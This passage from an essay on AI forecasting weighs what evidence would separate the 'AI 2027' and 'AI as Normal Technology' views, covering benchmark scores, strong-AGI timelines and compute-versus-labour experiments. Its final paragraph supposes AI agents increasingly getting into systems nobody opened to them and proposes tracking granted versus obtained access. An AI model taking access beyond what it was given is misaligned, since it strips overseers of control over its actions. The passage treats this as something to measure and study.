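Many results that people treat as evidence for one side are compatible with both. In November 2025, writers from the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that by 2027 or 2028 AI might match or beat human experts on most existing tests, including ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with unstated rules. GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard version of that test in September 2026 therefore doesn't favour either camp. They also agreed that in 2029 an AI might still fail to book a flight to Paris reliably, so such a failure wouldn't settle much either.

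Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* about "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work together at least as well as the best humans. They accept that their view will have failed if somebody builds and deploys such a system within about ten years. At the time, three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. If 2035 passes without such a system, their expectations will have been wrong too, though that test is years away.

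Earlier evidence could come from AI companies. If AI leads most of the research at a company for two years and its models still improve at the old rate, the AI Futures Project should expect a much slower takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor should worry if progress speeds up while the supply of chips stays level, especially in work where a computer can't check the answer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which companies give their research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and of computing power for experiments. If extra labour alone produced much faster progress, a shortage of computing power would be less likely to stop an acceleration. They admit that the experiment would be expensive. Using AI labour instead of human labour would cost less, and asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both would be cheaper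 still.

To measure power, researchers would instead need records of the access companies gave their agents and the access the agents obtained. If agents stayed within the access they were given as models improved, people would still be deciding how much autonomy to grant, as Narayanan and Kapoor say they do. If agents increasingly got into systems that nobody had opened to them, slow adoption by cautious institutions would offer less protection. The records would also show whether companies widened their agents' permissions only after long trials or as soon as a competitor had.
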